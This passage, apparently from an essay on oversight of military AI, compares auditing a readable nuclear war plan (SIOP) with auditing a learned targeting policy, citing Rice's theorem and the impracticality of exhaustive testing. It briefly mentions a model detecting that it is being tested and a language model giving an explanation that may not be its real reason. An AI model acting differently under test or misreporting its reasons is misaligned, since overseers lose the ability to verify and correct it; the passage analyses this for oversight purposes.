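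Trials of the SIOP and trials of a learned policy would serve different purposes. If a president ordered a particular option and left out China, anyone with the plan could look up which targets remained. Trials would have been useful for finding out whether the missiles worked, the bombers arrived and the orders reached the crews. A simulation of a learned policy can show which attack the policy would choose, but it can't test the missiles, bombers or communications, because its designers have to assume how these would perform. Many trials of a learned policy are therefore needed only because there is no written plan to read.

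A readable rule also makes testing more efficient. If an analyst can tell from a program's code that it treats a class of situations alike, one trial can test the entire class. With a learned policy, the auditor usually doesn't know which situations belong together, so thousands of trials may all miss the condition that matters. The results are even harder to trust if the model can detect that it is being tested.

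Auditing also has a mathematical limit. Kroll and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of interest. An auditor could still, in principle, check a particular learned policy with a fixed size and a finite set of inputs by trying every input, but the number of inputs makes this impractical. A crisis described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

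An organization could avoid some of these problems by having a learned system draft a war plan in peacetime rather than choose attacks during a crisis. The plan would be an ordinary list of weapons and aim points. Civilians could count the weapons aimed at the Moscow area, recalculate the damage expectancies and compare the targets with the guidance, much as Miller's team did. They would have more trouble finding out why the system had included a bridge that no army used. If the system was a language model, they could ask it, but they would have to check whether its answer was the real reason, as they would with an officer.
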